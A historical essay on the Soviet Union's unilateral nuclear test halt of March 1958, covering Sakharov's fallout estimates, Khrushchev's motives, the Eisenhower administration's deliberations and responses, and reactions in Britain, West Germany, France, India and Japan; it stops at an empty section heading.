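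He then estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill up to 10,000 people over the next 5,000 years, according to sakharov.space's *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. He assumed that radiation has no safe threshold, so even a tiny dose slightly raises the risk of illness or genetic damage. The added risk to any one person would be too small to notice, but it falls on everyone alive and on their descendants for thousands of years, so the total harm is large. By this estimate, the roughly 3.4 megatons that the Soviet Union exploded between January and March 1958 would eventually kill up to 34,000 people.

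The long period comes largely from radioactive carbon, the subject of one of Sakharov's two 1958 articles. Neutrons from an explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into this carbon. Plants absorb it, and animals and people eat the plants. About half of the carbon remains after 5,700 years. Fusion also releases neutrons, so the "clean" bomb that the American laboratories wanted would produce it too. Sakharov's work gave Moscow a reply to one of the main American arguments for further tests.

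Kurchatov, who knew Sakharov's views, asked him for both articles, one for scientists and one for the general public, and gave him a way to publish them. Kurchatov had spoken for the halt in the Supreme Soviet, and that autumn he appealed to Khrushchev not to resume testing. If any scientist influenced the March decision, it was most likely Kurchatov, because he supported a halt and had access to the leadership.

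Sakharov's articles cannot have caused the March halt, because he did not have the popular one ready until May. Khrushchev personally approved it, and it appeared in several languages in a magazine for foreign readers, but people in the Soviet Union could not get it. Khrushchev evidently found the science useful abroad but saw no need to alarm his own citizens, even though they lived closest to the Soviet test sites.

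Khrushchev's other actions also count against concern about fallout as a main motive. After Pauling delivered his petition, the Soviet Union exploded its four largest bombs of the winter, and Khrushchev quoted the petition to Zhou two weeks after the series ended. In the autumn he ordered his scientists to prepare for new tests. Sakharov recalled that the leaders had decided this "politically without regard to its technical aspects". When Sakharov objected to another round of tests in 1961, Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians.

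The scientists' worry did not depend on official encouragement. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Adamskii described how he and other physicists at Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Sakharov worked, tried to persuade the leadership to ban all tests except underground ones because of the medical danger of fallout. Their effort shows that Soviet weapons scientists could hold such views and press them on their government, but it took place during the negotiations that began in October 1958. For the months before the halt, there is good evidence that Sakharov was worried, but much less evidence that anyone in the Presidium acted on such a worry.

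### The plan to spend less on arms

On 6 January 1958 Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 300,000 men, including 41,000 in East Germany and 17,000 in Hungary, on top of the reductions it had claimed since 1955. Khrushchev had explained the thinking in December, when he said that advances in science and technology let the country keep its forces strong at lower cost. In an analysis sent to NATO three days after the announcement, the U.S. Department of State judged that Moscow had timed it for its effect abroad, but that the cut was also desirable for economic reasons.

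On 25 March, six days before the test halt, the government also decided to scrap 250 naval vessels, including cruisers and destroyers. Khrushchev told Mao that summer, in a conversation that Pantsov and Pivovarov reconstruct from the archives, that missiles had made big surface ships pointless. He said he had described British cruisers to Anthony Eden as "floating steel coffins". He had also promised in November 1957 that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in its most important products within fifteen years, and he could use the money and men saved from the navy for that.

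Khrushchev's own explanation to a fellow leader is strong evidence about ships, but it is hard to extend to nuclear tests. He could do with fewer soldiers and cruisers because he was relying on missiles, and missiles needed warheads. Seeking a cheaper defence therefore gave him a reason to finish testing the warheads for the R-12 and the R-13, and a test halt worked against that.

The direct saving was probably modest as well, since the halt did not cover weapons production or missiles. But the halt could have saved money indirectly if it led to a summit and then to calmer relations, which would have made it easier for Khrushchev to cut his forces further. The State Department's analysts thought the troop cut also aimed to slow Western rearmament, which would also have relieved the Soviet budget indirectly. On this view, Khrushchev wanted a summit partly to save money.

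The troop cut resembles the test halt most closely in its form. In both cases Moscow acted alone and called on the West to follow, and outsiders could reasonably ask how much it had given up. Thompson suspected the 300,000 men had already been counted in the earlier reductions. The State Department thought some of them might be soldiers Moscow had called up during a Middle East crisis the previous autumn and was about to send home anyway.

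## Why did Washington not announce a halt first?

American officials had about a week's warning of the Soviet halt, and Dulles proposed that Eisenhower announce an American halt first, to begin once the Hardtack tests were over. Strauss and the Pentagon objected, and at a White House meeting on 24 March Eisenhower and his advisers dropped the idea.

### Dulles changes his mind

In January Dulles had opposed a very similar proposal from Stassen, who wanted to offer Moscow a two-year halt from September 1958. Dulles said he might accept it on technical and military grounds, but not on foreign policy grounds. By late March foreign policy was his main reason for wanting a halt.

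On 20 March he told the National Security Council that in the English-language newspapers he had seen on a recent trip to the Far East, the only news from the Soviet Union was what its leaders wanted people to read, while the headlines from America were about bellicose speeches by congressmen. He admitted that he did not know what to do about it. Eisenhower was worried too. In *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*, written at about this time, he warned that the more people believed Soviet propaganda, "the greater the risk of American isolation".

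Three days after the Council meeting, Dulles telephoned Eisenhower in Augusta, Georgia. According to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles*, Dulles told him of credible reports that Moscow would announce a unilateral halt when its current tests ended. He wanted Eisenhower to say that the coming summer's series would be the last of his administration. The pledge would cover only a couple of years, since a president could not bind his successor, and Dulles thought it would be "quite dramatic and would not cost much". If the Soviets went first, he said, "we would be aping them".

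Dulles wanted the announcement made the next day. He could not see Eisenhower much before three in the afternoon, and a briefing came first. If Eisenhower agreed, he was to telephone Macmillan by five o'clock, ten at night in London. That left less than two hours to decide whether to abandon a position the Western allies had shared since August.

### The meeting of 24 March

Dulles gave his own account of the argument in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*. He began with an intelligence estimate that Khrushchev might announce a voluntary suspension within two or three days. The estimate was right except for the timing, which was off by a few days.

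Dulles argued that such an announcement would put the United States in an awkward position, and that the world's good opinion was "vital to our cause in the long run". He thought the contest with Moscow involved more than winning a war.

Strauss strongly opposed Dulles, as did Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, opposed him "to some extent". Quarles knew the subject well. On 21 March he had sent the Bethe panel the Department of Defense's *The Effects of a Total Suspension or Cessation of Nuclear Testing* (1958), which dealt with a halt beginning on 1 September, close to the date Dulles had in mind.

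Dulles recorded only Twining's objection in any detail. Twining suggested that America's allies "might feel that we have become frightened". This impressed Dulles, who also worried that, without preparation, Macmillan and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, might feel that Washington had played into the hands of their political enemies.

Both men had reason to feel that way. The Bundestag was to vote on nuclear arms for West Germany the next day, and many of Adenauer's opponents would have welcomed an American statement that the West could do without more tests. An American promise to stop after the summer would also have made it harder for Macmillan to resist Labour and continue British tests. Dulles did not give these reasons in his account, but they probably explain why he named these two leaders.

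Eisenhower asked whether he could make the announcement less formally, as a more or less routine administrative matter. That might have alarmed the allies less, but it would have lost the drama Dulles wanted. The group saw difficulties with this version too and let the proposal drop.

Time pressure weakened Dulles's case. To announce a halt before Moscow did, Eisenhower would have had to act within a day or two, which left no time to prepare the allies. He would also have had to decide without the Bethe panel's report, which the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* dates to 27 March. Dulles's list of those present does not include Killian, whose scientists were more open to a halt than Strauss was.

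### What Eisenhower would have said

Dulles had brought a draft statement, which he gave to Strauss and Quarles but not to Eisenhower. The draft had Eisenhower confirm the summer's Pacific tests and say that he did not intend to authorise any more for two years afterwards. It also had him say that the country would by then have "very great and flexible nuclear deterrent strength" and that he saw "no early need" for further testing.

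The draft and the Soviet announcement a week later had some of the same weaknesses.

| | Dulles's draft | Soviet announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | After the summer's Pacific tests | 31 March, after the winter's tests |
| Length | Two years | No end date |
| What rivals had to do | Nothing | Stop testing too |
| Grounds for resuming | "The interest of the free world" | Continued testing by the other powers |
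| Fallout from tests | Not dangerous | A reason to stop |

Both governments would have finished a large test series before stopping, and both left themselves grounds for resuming tests. The American grounds were vaguer, since a president could decide for himself what the interest of the free world required. But Dulles's draft did not make the halt depend on what Moscow did, and it proposed that much of any later testing take place underground, where no radiation would reach the atmosphere.

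The draft's largest change of policy was that Eisenhower would have stopped testing without requiring a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons. He would still have said that the real danger was the growing stockpiles, and that he hoped the announcement would help negotiations on them.

### Strauss's alternative

Strauss also brought a paper, which Dulles thought repeated "our whole 'cut-off' theme" and would not have much of "a public relations aspect". Dulles also argued that Eisenhower could decide alone not to hold another test series, but would have to negotiate with the allies to change the West's agreed disarmament proposals, and by then Moscow would have acted.

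This was a good argument, but Dulles seems to have given it up within a day. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* records that Strauss telephoned on 25 March to say that Dulles had "swung around" to his line of thinking. Strauss added that this left a "vacuum", because the meeting had adopted neither paper. If his own proposal went ahead, he wanted congressional leaders from both parties to hear it first.

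Goodpaster was recording Strauss's account of a call from Dulles, and Strauss had an interest in reporting that Dulles had changed his mind. If he had, it did not last, since he was pressing for a halt again by the end of April. Either way, the Soviet announcement was still six days away, and Washington made no further attempt to announce a halt first.

### The offer of observers at a "clean" test

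In *The President's News Conference* (1958), Eisenhower announced on 26 March that the United States would ask the United Nations to choose scientists to observe a large test explosion with "drastically reduced" fallout in the Pacific that summer. It would be the first such invitation to any test. Eisenhower hoped that the observers would come from the United Nations committee on radiation, whose members included the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, though he could not say whether those two would accept.

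The idea of having a United Nations team verify clean weapons came from people who wanted testing to continue. Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, trace it to June 1957, when Ernest Lawrence suggested it to Eisenhower on a visit with Teller to promote the weapons. Eisenhower told his visitors that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". But he was interested, and within weeks he was speaking in public about bombs with 96 percent less fallout.

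By early 1958 some of his advisers wanted a broader campaign of this kind. *Memorandum to the President* (1958), dated 14 February, warned that people saw an end to testing as overdue and "forced from a reluctant United States". It proposed persuading the world that American tests had positive value and that stopping them carried risks. The use of observers fitted this approach well, though it may not have resulted from it. The State Department's list of papers on the planned test includes a memorandum from the United States Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service.

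The offer was a weak reply to the fear of fallout. The observers would see only one explosion in a series, and the others could be as dirty as before. A clean test also would not prove that the United States would use clean bombs in a war. Teller himself had told Eisenhower that it was fairly easy to make a clean weapon dirty with "additives".

The argument for clean weapons was stronger for war than for peacetime testing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 360th NSC Meeting* (1958), on 27 March the civil defence chief showed a chart of a simulated attack on the United States. In the simulation, dirty weapons killed or injured 51.3 million people, and clean ones 30.4 million. But few of those protesting against tests were asking for weapons that would make nuclear war less deadly.

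The arrangements also moved slowly. White House notes from early April, headed *Pre-press Conference*, show that the invitation had still not gone out, partly because officials were waiting for the Secretary General to return. Observers could bring cameras but could not launch rockets to take their own simple measurements. Afterwards they would go to Berkeley, California, to help evaluate the data.

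At the same news conference, a reporter asked Eisenhower about a Soviet halt, since Khrushchev had been hinting at one for weeks. Eisenhower answered that he knew nothing "about the possibility of their making a statement". This was untrue, because he had heard the intelligence estimate two days earlier, though he may have been protecting it.

### What Dulles said afterwards

On 1 April, the day after the Soviet announcement, Dulles told reporters about the White House meeting. According to *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958), in the Press, he said that the United States had decided it could not embark on a plan merely for propaganda purposes. The notes for Eisenhower's news conference included the same argument and added the risk to national security.

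This differs from what Dulles had written in private. The objection he recorded in his account of the meeting was about the allies, and he did not mention anyone rejecting the halt as propaganda. He had also criticised Strauss's paper for having too little publicity value.

Dulles's explanation also hid the fact that he had proposed the halt himself. Senator Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, asserted that Dulles had advised Eisenhower to reject it. American and foreign newspapers were soon blaming the administration for a missed chance.

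Eisenhower was not scheduled to announce a test ban when Moscow announced its halt, though some later accounts say he was. Dulles wanted an announcement on 24 March, but Eisenhower never approved one, and the proposal was dropped a week before the Supreme Soviet met. Dulles's draft may have caused some of the confusion, because he wrote it like a press release, with the words "President Eisenhower announced today". The draft stated only the president's intentions for two years, which fell well short of a ban.

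### Would going first have looked like restraint?

Announcing a halt first would probably not have won over world opinion for long. Eisenhower had approved the Hardtack test series on 9 August 1957 (Strauss, 1957, *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*), and the first explosion was five weeks away. People who feared fallout would have faced a summer of it before the halt began. A promise to stop after one more series would hardly have satisfied Nehru, whose government wanted an immediate halt.

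Eisenhower later complained to Khrushchev about the timing of the Soviet halt, but his complaint would have applied more strongly to Dulles's plan. Under that plan, Washington would have claimed credit for stopping while its tests were still to come, whereas Moscow had at least completed its tests first.

The reasons in the draft would not have helped either. Eisenhower was to say that tests were harmless and that the United States would soon not need any more for a while, so a reader could fairly conclude that he was giving up something he did not want.

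Dulles was probably right that the United States would lose little by halting tests. It had held large Pacific series in 1954 and 1956, so a two-year halt after Hardtack would have fitted into the usual gap between Pacific series, and it would mainly have given up tests in Nevada. Strauss and the Pentagon would have disputed this.

Still, promising a later halt would have helped Washington somewhat in April. Moscow could have announced its own halt anyway, and Soviet diplomats would have pointed out that theirs had already started. But Eisenhower could have answered with a date for stopping and a promise not to test for two years, without requiring a cut-off in the production of fissile material. Without such an offer, he had to defend the Hardtack tests by inviting observers to watch one of the explosions.

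Postponing the Hardtack test series would have shown restraint much more clearly. According to Dulles's account of the meeting, nobody proposed this. The Bethe panel's members disagreed about a later halt, but the panel called stopping before the series ended "undesirable and practically not feasible".

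## How did Western governments and newspapers read the Soviet halt?

On 1 April, the day after the announcement, the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958) gave Eisenhower and other senior officials a secret assessment of the halt. The analysts judged that Moscow had timed it "to embarrass the United States", which was about to start its own tests. They thought Moscow also wanted to exploit the arguments in Britain and West Germany over nuclear weapons, and to push Washington into asking for less inspection in any negotiations on testing.

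They still took the halt seriously, seeing it as a major move in a long campaign to set nuclear weapons apart from ordinary ones and so make it harder for the West to use them in response to an attack. They expected Moscow to call next for a universal promise never to use nuclear weapons. They had also noticed from earlier troop cuts that Moscow preferred to press the West with unilateral steps, because signed agreements would bring inspectors.

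Two days later the CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1958) described Khrushchev's hopes in more detail. He "probably expected" the halt to cause "confusion, friction, and indecision" throughout the Western world. In Britain, it might help the left of the Labour Party commit the party to opposing nuclear tests and weapons production altogether. In West Germany, it might help the Social Democrats overturn the Bundestag's vote for nuclear arms, and in France it would help the Communists' campaign against missile sites. Most of this appears to be inference from Soviet speeches and past behaviour.

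In the first week, the halt caused friction mostly within countries, while the allied governments stayed fairly close together. Governments were cautious and sceptical, and opposition parties were much readier to believe Moscow. In Australia, for example, the foreign minister advised caution, while the leader of the opposition warned against dismissing the offer as propaganda. Analysts thought Moscow would probably argue that a halt needed no inspection agreement, but within a day or so Khrushchev said in Budapest that he would accept international supervision.

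### Washington's public answer

Within an hour of the Soviet announcement, the State Department issued a reply that Eisenhower had approved. *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, summarises it. Washington called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre, meant to make the Soviet government look peace-loving while it defied the United Nations. It warned the free world not to weaken its defences in return for a promise that Moscow could secretly break at any time.

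According to Time, Dulles conceded that week that Moscow had won "a certain propaganda victory, or at least, a success". But he said the American tests would go ahead, to develop smaller and cleaner battlefield weapons.

At his news conference on 2 April, Eisenhower confirmed that his government had discussed giving up tests on its own and had decided against it. A reporter, Henry Taylor, then reminded him that a week earlier he had seemed convinced that outsiders could detect any nuclear test during a ban. This was awkward because Washington's first reply had relied heavily on the danger of secret tests. CriticalPast's *Dwight Eisenhower 130th press conference newsman asks Henry Taylor*, a film archive's description of the footage, reports the exchange.

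On 4 April the State Department answered Khrushchev's speeches in Budapest by accusing him of distorting the American position against a background of Soviet "slaughter" and "treachery" in Hungary, *U.S. Says Russia Is Distorting Issues* reported. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

Eisenhower gave the fullest reply in his letter to Khrushchev of 8 April. Besides complaining about the timing and the exit clause, he argued that "the heart of the nuclear problem" was the weapons rather than the tests. He reasoned that if the powers dealt dependably with the weapons, they would naturally suspend the tests. He asked Khrushchev to accept his "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, under which both countries would move nuclear material from weapons to peaceful uses under international supervision.

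He also contrasted Soviet secrecy with American openness. In March 1957 he and Macmillan had promised to keep announcing their test series well in advance. They had also offered to register tests with the United Nations and allow limited observation if the Soviet Union did the same, but Moscow never responded. The complaint was fair, since Moscow did not announce its tests in advance.

Near the end of the letter, Eisenhower suggested that experts from both sides start work at once on what controls a disarmament programme would need. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, had already proposed a joint study of controls on testing in July 1957, on behalf of the Western powers. But Eisenhower now said that the United States would begin before the two sides had agreed on any of the disarmament proposals. He still expected a test halt to come only as part of a "broad disarmament agreement".

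### What American officials said in private

Officials took much the same position in private as in public. *Pre-press Conference*, the notes for Eisenhower's news conference, says that the United States would stop testing once production had stopped and inspection had begun. The notes differ from the public statements mainly in showing more concern about publicity. They mention a list of 17 American proposals to Moscow and include a question about whether there was any way to get them into the newspapers, since Soviet proposals always seemed to be "big news".

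Eisenhower's press secretary, Hagerty, made the most inventive suggestion. In *Informal Memorandum From Hagerty to Eisenhower*, he admitted that his ideas were "in the propaganda field" and might give people "the jitters". He wanted Eisenhower to take the Soviet statement at face value and invite the leaders of the nuclear powers to a conference, perhaps within a month, at the United Nations in New York or Geneva. All the other members would watch and, in effect, judge the leaders' sincerity. The conference would try to combine an end to testing and weapons production with inspection. If Khrushchev agreed to come, the United States would postpone the Hardtack tests for a limited time.

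At the White House meeting two weeks earlier, nobody had proposed postponing Hardtack. Hagerty's plan kept the cut-off, which Moscow had already refused, so Khrushchev might well have turned the plan down. But he would then have been rejecting a conference that would have paused American testing, at least for a while.

Dulles and Eisenhower discussed the plan by telephone on 7 April. According to the State Department record, Dulles saw a chance to put Khrushchev "behind the propaganda eight ball", meaning at a disadvantage. Eisenhower thought Hagerty "might have something" and that the approach might "make Khrushchev squirm". He was also prepared to consider postponing the tests, though he doubted this was still possible with everyone already in the Pacific. The letter did not include the plan, and the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published record,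 gives no reason.

Dulles had told reporters six days earlier that the United States could not stop testing merely for propaganda. In private, he and the president were now considering a postponement partly because it would embarrass Khrushchev. This undermines their complaint that Moscow was acting with world opinion in mind, though it does not make their military objections to a permanent halt insincere.

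On the morning of 8 April, Eisenhower and Dulles discussed by phone what the letter committed them to. Dulles expected reporters to ask whether the United States would study inspection for a test halt without also studying it for a cut-off. Eisenhower called the question "not an easy one", and Dulles said he would "try to duck it a little", according to the State Department record of the call. They agreed that starting control in any field would be a step forward. This slightly softened the American position, because it opened the way to a technical conference on testing alone, which met that summer.

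Eisenhower had assured Khrushchev that American tests could not "appreciably" affect human health, and he also feared now that reporters might "jump him" over that word. He told Dulles he meant that the effect was unnoticeable. But Sakharov's estimates of thousands of deaths rested on risks too small to notice in any one person.

### Macmillan and the House of Commons

Macmillan faced questions in the Commons on 1 April, before he had the full text of Gromyko's speech. He neither welcomed nor rejected the halt (Hansard, 1958). He noted that the Soviet announcement came after an "extensive and accelerated" Soviet series, just before the American tests and in the middle of a British series. He said he would consult Britain's allies before replying formally.

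Macmillan preferred to talk about a summit, where he hoped the leaders could settle the question of testing. On the day of the Soviet announcement, Britain, France and the United States had sent Moscow a note proposing that diplomats begin preparations for a summit in the second half of April.

Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, asked Macmillan to declare that Britain was willing to suspend its tests and to propose immediate talks on controls. Gaitskell pointed out that Moscow had offered a supervised halt in 1957. If the West had accepted it, he said, the Soviet tests Macmillan was complaining about would never have happened. He may have been too confident, because Moscow had wanted agreement in principle before the details of inspection, and the powers might still have been arguing about control posts that winter.

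Aneurin Bevan, Labour's spokesman on foreign affairs, asked why the government had not consulted its allies earlier, given that newspapers had been predicting the announcement for some time. He also asked what Macmillan would say if France insisted on its own tests, or if Moscow used the British and American tests as a reason to resume. Macmillan replied that Bevan was oversimplifying. Viscount Hinchingbrooke, a Conservative, urged Macmillan to complete the British series, after which Britain would be "on all fours with the Russians" and could consider a suspension.

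Macmillan's position changed little in the following weeks. On 16 April a Labour member asked whether Britain would now accept the Soviet offer of 1957 in principle, and Lloyd answered "No, Sir", according to Hansard. Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev on 21 April and again proposed a meeting of experts.

### "Trick" or "triumph"

British newspapers disagreed about what Moscow was doing. The *Daily Sketch* called the halt "K's Big April First Trick", while others took it at face value and wanted Britain to make a similar gesture. Many regretted that the Russians had won another propaganda victory and that Britain had not acted first. *The Times* complained that the West had lately let Moscow have "far too many easy successes", but according to the CIA, the paper still thought that Britain and the United States should carry out their planned tests before stopping.

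In West Germany, the government and nearly all the press welcomed the halt, provided it was more than propaganda. Newspapers close to the Social Democrats called on the United States and Britain to give up testing too. Adenauer said that if the Soviet move led to controlled disarmament worldwide, West Germany would not need to carry out the Bundestag's decision on nuclear arms. His answer committed him to very little, but it was more skilful than Washington's because he appeared to welcome the offer while keeping the condition that mattered to him.

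French commentators were more sceptical. The CIA noted that most French people favoured a French bomb. *Le Figaro* said that nobody could take the Soviet declaration seriously without some means of control. *Paris-Journal* was just as critical of the West, saying its policy did not give the impression of "really knowing what it wants".

American newspapers were hard on their own government. The *Washington Post* thought the announcement put the country in "an extremely ugly position before world opinion", as Time reported. The *Providence Journal*, quoted in Papers Past's *Press Views On A-Test Ban*, called the halt a "smashing propaganda victory". It especially criticized Washington for publicly predicting the move and then offering only "stale complaints" about insincerity. Some Democrats in Congress also accused the administration of being timid.

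Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, made the most complete case against the administration in her newspaper column, *My Day*, on 3 April. Roosevelt (1958) called the halt "a diplomatic triumph" that would help the Soviet Union with uncommitted nations that dreaded war. She blamed the administration for dealing with emergencies only after they arose. She had also found no enthusiasm for the "clean" bomb, and thought this was because people wanted no bombs at all.

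### Was it mere propaganda?

Western governments and newspapers gave four main reasons for calling the halt propaganda: its timing, the exit clause, the lack of inspection and the weapons it left in place. All four have some basis in the Soviet text or the events around it, but some are much stronger than others.

Macmillan and Eisenhower were right about the timing, and Moscow lost little at first by stopping. But this does not show that the offer was worthless, because a country that tests in series will nearly always choose to stop at the end of one. Gaitskell saw that if every power insisted on finishing its tests before a halt, one of them would always have tests left to make. Hinchingbrooke's plan had this weakness, since Moscow could have cited the new British results as a reason to test again.

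The exit clause is weaker evidence of bad faith, since few governments would promise never to test again while their rivals continued. Eisenhower had also reserved the right to test until a treaty came into force. But the clause made the announcement better propaganda. As Roosevelt saw, the Soviet promise depended on what the West did, so the United States and Britain would "bear the entire responsibility" for further tests. They would have had to hold off their own tests to find out whether Moscow meant its promise, and the chance to find out was one attraction of Hagerty's plan.

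The best Western argument concerned inspection. Moscow could have invited foreign observers or offered to let others build control posts on its territory straight away, but it did neither. Macmillan had said in 1957 that a country that set out to hide a test would almost certainly succeed. According to Hansard, he told the Commons on 3 April that he had "specific evidence" to confirm this but would not go into detail.

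Bevan answered that Eisenhower had recently said experts could detect any nuclear explosion "of any importance". The two claims are compatible if large explosions in the open air were easy to detect and some smaller or underground ones were not. Eisenhower's letter was more careful than some other Western statements, since it said only that countries could carry out "some types of tests" in secret. Most fallout came from large explosions in the open air. A halt without inspectors would therefore have stopped most of the fallout even if someone had cheated with small tests, but would have given less protection against a rival secretly improving its warheads.

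The West could also try to change the lack of inspection. John Strachey, another Labour member, asked Macmillan why he did not use the Soviet halt as an opportunity to propose a worldwide system of control. Roosevelt expected the Western public to ask for the same. Eisenhower's offer of technical talks went some way towards this, and was a better answer to Khrushchev than the charge of propaganda.

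The remaining complaint, about weapons stocks, was true but proved little, since Moscow had promised only to stop tests. *Nuclear Tests* (1958), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, argued that a halt without an end to production was "futile" and, for the West, dangerous. Its editors worried about the larger Soviet armies, which were a serious reason for the West to refuse a halt but had no bearing on whether Moscow was sincere. Hardtack would not reduce anyone's stocks either. People who feared fallout had good reason to want the tests stopped whether or not governments could agree about the bombs.

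Some American commentators agreed that the halt was propaganda but denied that this settled anything. "Of course it is propaganda," wrote the *Cleveland Plain Dealer*, "but of the most effective sort." The *Plain Dealer* expected the halt to win over millions of people who were growing more afraid of the tests. *Time* observed that people usually use the word "propaganda" for whatever influences others but not themselves, so a government that keeps using it risks thinking foreigners more gullible than its own citizens.

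Labour's leaders went further and treated the halt as an offer worth accepting. They cared less about Khrushchev's motives than about the effects of a halt by all three powers, which would reduce fallout and make it harder for France to justify its own tests. The West would have had to give up the new warheads it hoped to get from Hardtack and the British series. To judge whether that was worthwhile, even those who called the halt propaganda had to consider how much the West needed the warheads and how well it could detect cheating.

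The Press thought that people would say the West did not want to disarm if it refused to follow the Soviet halt, but that following would look like giving in to Moscow. The paper expected military needs to prevail for the present. On 29 April, the day after Britain and the United States both resumed testing, Gaitskell asked Macmillan, according to Hansard, whether it was really necessary to go on testing before the summit talks.

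## Did the halt win opinion in Asia and the non-aligned countries?

Many Asian and non-aligned governments had wanted nuclear tests to end long before the Soviet Union stopped testing, so they had good reason to welcome the halt. It is much harder to show that the halt made them trust Moscow more. They kept asking all the nuclear powers to stop testing, and in the UN General Assembly that autumn they proposed their own text instead of supporting the Soviet one.

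### How Moscow tried to reach them

Moscow had several channels besides ordinary diplomacy, including the World Peace Council and the Afro-Asian Solidarity Conference. The Council, founded in 1950 with Soviet backing, organised petitions and congresses against the bomb. The conference met in Cairo at the turn of 1957–58. Orthmann (2009), in *Records of the U.S. Information Agency*, lists an American report on the preparations entitled "A People's Bandung", after the Indonesian city where Asian and African governments had met in 1955 without the Soviet Union. The Cairo conference brought together political movements and solidarity committees, including a Soviet delegation, so its resolutions did not commit any government.

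According to Orthmann, a July 1958 report by the US Information Agency sorted Soviet radio commentaries by theme and region, and the themes included colonialism and race relations as well as disarmament. Moscow could win sympathy in Asia and Africa on colonialism or race relations without halting its nuclear tests.

Khrushchev also wrote to governments that had no bomb, including China's. According to Papers Past, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper had already called the halt "a great initiative" and predicted that people everywhere would welcome it with "boundless gratitude". But China was a Soviet ally, so its party newspaper had little choice but to praise the halt.

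Khrushchev's talk on 13 September 1958 with Professor K. Yasui, of the Japanese movement against the bomb, shows most clearly what he wanted from foreign publics. *A Brief Record of Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Prof. K. Yasui* (1958), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records Yasui's regret that the United States and Britain were still testing. Khrushchev told him that Soviet tests would resume in October. He said this would give people "new opportunities" to force Washington and London into an agreement, naming the Americans, the West Germans and the Japanese in particular.

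Khrushchev expected the same people to press the West whether the Soviet Union stopped testing or started again. He also gave Yasui a military reason, saying he could not let the other two powers change a balance of forces that had developed "in our favor".

Yasui said "we well understand" the Soviet position and repeated that his movement wanted all countries to stop. He was a sympathetic visitor, and he had a favour to ask. He hoped his daughter could study at Moscow University, and Khrushchev agreed to that as well.

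### India

The actions of Nehru's government before and after the halt are the best guide to how far India agreed with Moscow. On 5 January 1958 Nehru and the Czechoslovak prime minister, Viliam Široký, called for an immediate end to tests as a first step towards disarmament, in a communiqué reported in Papers Past's *Nehru And Siroky Call For End*. They thought ending tests would create an atmosphere in which the powers could make progress on a wider scheme. Moscow also wanted to end tests first, while the West wanted to settle the wider scheme before doing so.

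In February the president of India told parliament that Prime Minister Nehru had appealed to the leaders of both the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend their tests, according to Lok Sabha (1958), the record of parliament's lower house. When the Soviet Union stopped testing in March, it did what he had asked, for the time being.

India also wanted inspection, which the Soviet resolution had left out. In November the Indian delegate, Lall, told the General Assembly that international controls were necessary, imperative and urgent (UN General Assembly, *779th Plenary Meeting*, 1958). India differed from the United States mainly in wanting the tests to stop while the powers worked out the controls.

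### Japan

Japan was an American ally but also the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, and fallout reached it from both Soviet and Western tests. Its politicians had already argued about whom to blame. According to a diplomatic report at ICAAD, the opposition Socialists decided in February 1956 to submit a resolution to the Diet, Japan's parliament, calling for a test ban and appealing to the United States in particular to cancel its spring tests. The governing Liberal Democrats drafted their own version to ward off criticism, and the joint resolution that followed mentioned Soviet tests first.

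In April 1957 Khrushchev tried to turn Japanese feeling against the West by suggesting that Japan and the Soviet Union jointly urge Britain and the United States to suspend their tests. The Soviet Union was also testing at the time, but the appeal would have criticised only the other two powers. The Japanese prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, replied that he would consider the proposal only if it came through normal diplomatic channels, according to Papers Past's *Joint Appeal Proposal*.

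Kishi preferred to complain to each government separately. A week later, a Japanese diplomat in Washington delivered a note about the coming Nevada tests that also asked for a suspension of all tests, according to Papers Past's *Japan Asks U.S. To Halt Atom Tests*. Kishi also pressed the British, and Macmillan replied that the "free Asian nations" benefited from the Western deterrent's protection (Papers Past, *Britain’s Answer to Japan*). In a letter printed in Eisenhower's *Exchange of Messages Between the President and the Prime Minister of Japan*, Kishi asked Eisenhower to make "a thorough study" of a Japanese proposal at the United Nations.

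Moscow received complaints too. The Japanese ambassador, Kadowaki, told Khrushchev that Japanese stations had detected five Soviet tests in two weeks, all without advance notice. He added that the tests had contaminated the air over Japan and that his government had been forced to tell the public, according to the *Record of Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Ambassador of Japan S. Kadowaki* in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

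Japanese public anger seems to have turned toward the country whose fallout was reaching Japan. In the spring of 1957 many Japanese were protesting against the British hydrogen bomb tests planned for Christmas Island. Then Soviet explosions brought the heaviest fallout ever recorded in Japan, and the government warned people to cover their wells and not to drink rainwater. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that for a while the Japanese were angrier with Russia than with Britain. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, a rally in Hiroshima on 20 April, at the end of a sit-in of nearly a month, called on all three nuclear powers to stop testing.

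The halt probably helped Moscow in Japan for as long as it lasted. The Hiroshima rally had named all three testing powers as offenders, but when Yasui met Khrushchev in September 1958, he told him that the Japanese people were protesting against the tests of "these two countries", meaning the United States and Britain. Yasui may have been polite to his host, but Moscow had stopped adding to the fallout over Japan that summer while the other two had not. Even someone with no sympathy for communism could see a reason to single them out. For the same reason, Moscow could expect to lose this advantage once it tested again.

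### Egypt, Indonesia and Yugoslavia

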